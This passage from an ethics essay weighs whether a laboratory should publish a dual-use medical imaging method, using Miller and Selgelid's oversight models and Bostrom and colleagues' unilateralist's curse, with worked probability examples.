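Miller and Selgelid reject leaving the decision to publish entirely to researchers or to the government. They see merit in two other arrangements but don't choose between them. In one, researchers and editors still decide what to publish, but they must be trained in the risks and work in licensed laboratories. In the other, an independent authority of scientists, ethicists and security experts with access to secrets can block a paper. Such an authority should be less biased, but researchers might avoid important subjects for fear that it would block their work.

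Both arrangements are national, so neither gives foreigners a say. An international body could give them one, but it would be poorly suited to examining an unpublished method if the rival had a seat on it. It could instead set general standards, such as a duty to consider foreign patients, while a national authority examined each paper. The authority could also ask foreign doctors, without telling them about the method, how much harm unreliable scans cause.

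### When one laboratory is enough

Even well-meaning researchers may publish too much if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the one who views it most favourably will probably act. The more people there are, the more likely at least one has greatly overestimated the action's value.

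Suppose five laboratories have each discovered the image method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the true value of publication is −1. Each laboratory estimates this value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Each laboratory then has about a 16% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one of the five publishes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With ten laboratories, it is about 82%.

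If the five voted and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about 3%, because at least three would have to make the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues suggest voting as a remedy, along with sharing information and being more cautious when others could also act. Laboratories that don't know about one another can't vote, but each can consider how a vote would probably go.

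These remedies depend on the errors being at least partly independent. If all five laboratories rely on the same mistaken report about the rival's drones, a vote won't correct the mistake. National law may not help either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each laboratory follows its own country's law, the country with the most favourable view of publication may allow it, and the problem reappears between states.

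Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that the world has often benefited from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access would probably have voted against it. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include the people affected as well as those able to act. That wider group might have supported Ellsberg. For the image method, it would include patients and the people who live where the drones might fly.

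### Why officials may withhold too much

The curse also works in reverse when any one of several parties can block an action. Suppose publishing the method has a true value of 1, meaning it would do more good than harm, but needs approval from the researcher, the university, the funder, a ministry and an international body. If each makes errors like those of the laboratories, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again about 58%. Requiring another approval makes losing a useful defence more likely.

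Officials also have personal reasons to refuse. If a published method later turns up in a crashed drone, journalists and politicians can ask which official approved the paper. Blocking the paper is less risky for the official, because a patient with a missed tumour will never know that a better method existed. In 1997 an American commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government kept too much secret.

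A government could reduce this bias by requiring officials to estimate in writing the harm that secrecy would do. It could also make the restriction expire on a set date unless someone justifies renewing it.

### The best case for each choice

The moral case for publishing the image method is strongest if the rival would soon discover it anyway. Withholding it would then leave patients unprotected while barely delaying the drones, and by publishing, the laboratory would contribute little to any wrong. Publication would also make the method available to hospitals that no company or government would have chosen to help. The case would be weaker if few hospitals were likely to use the method, and it would fail if the laboratory learned that the rival was attacking civilians and couldn't improve its drones without the method.

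Someone who favours selective sharing can appeal to the duty to minimise foreseen harm. If the laboratory can give the method to the makers of scanning software and keep it from the drone engineers for several years, publishing everything would expose people to a danger the laboratory could have avoided. This argument fails if the scanning software reveals the method or if a recipient is likely to leak it. It is also much weaker if only hospitals in rich countries benefit, because the patients with the strongest claim to help would still not receive it.

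Withholding is easiest to defend when the laboratory has good reason to expect that its work would help the rival kill innocent people. It can still publish later if the danger passes, and radiologists may catch many of the software's mistakes in the meantime. The laboratory would have much less reason to withhold if the rival developed the method itself, or if many hospitals had no radiologist to check the scans. Good evidence that the method would make the drones kill fewer civilians overall could even be a reason to publish it.
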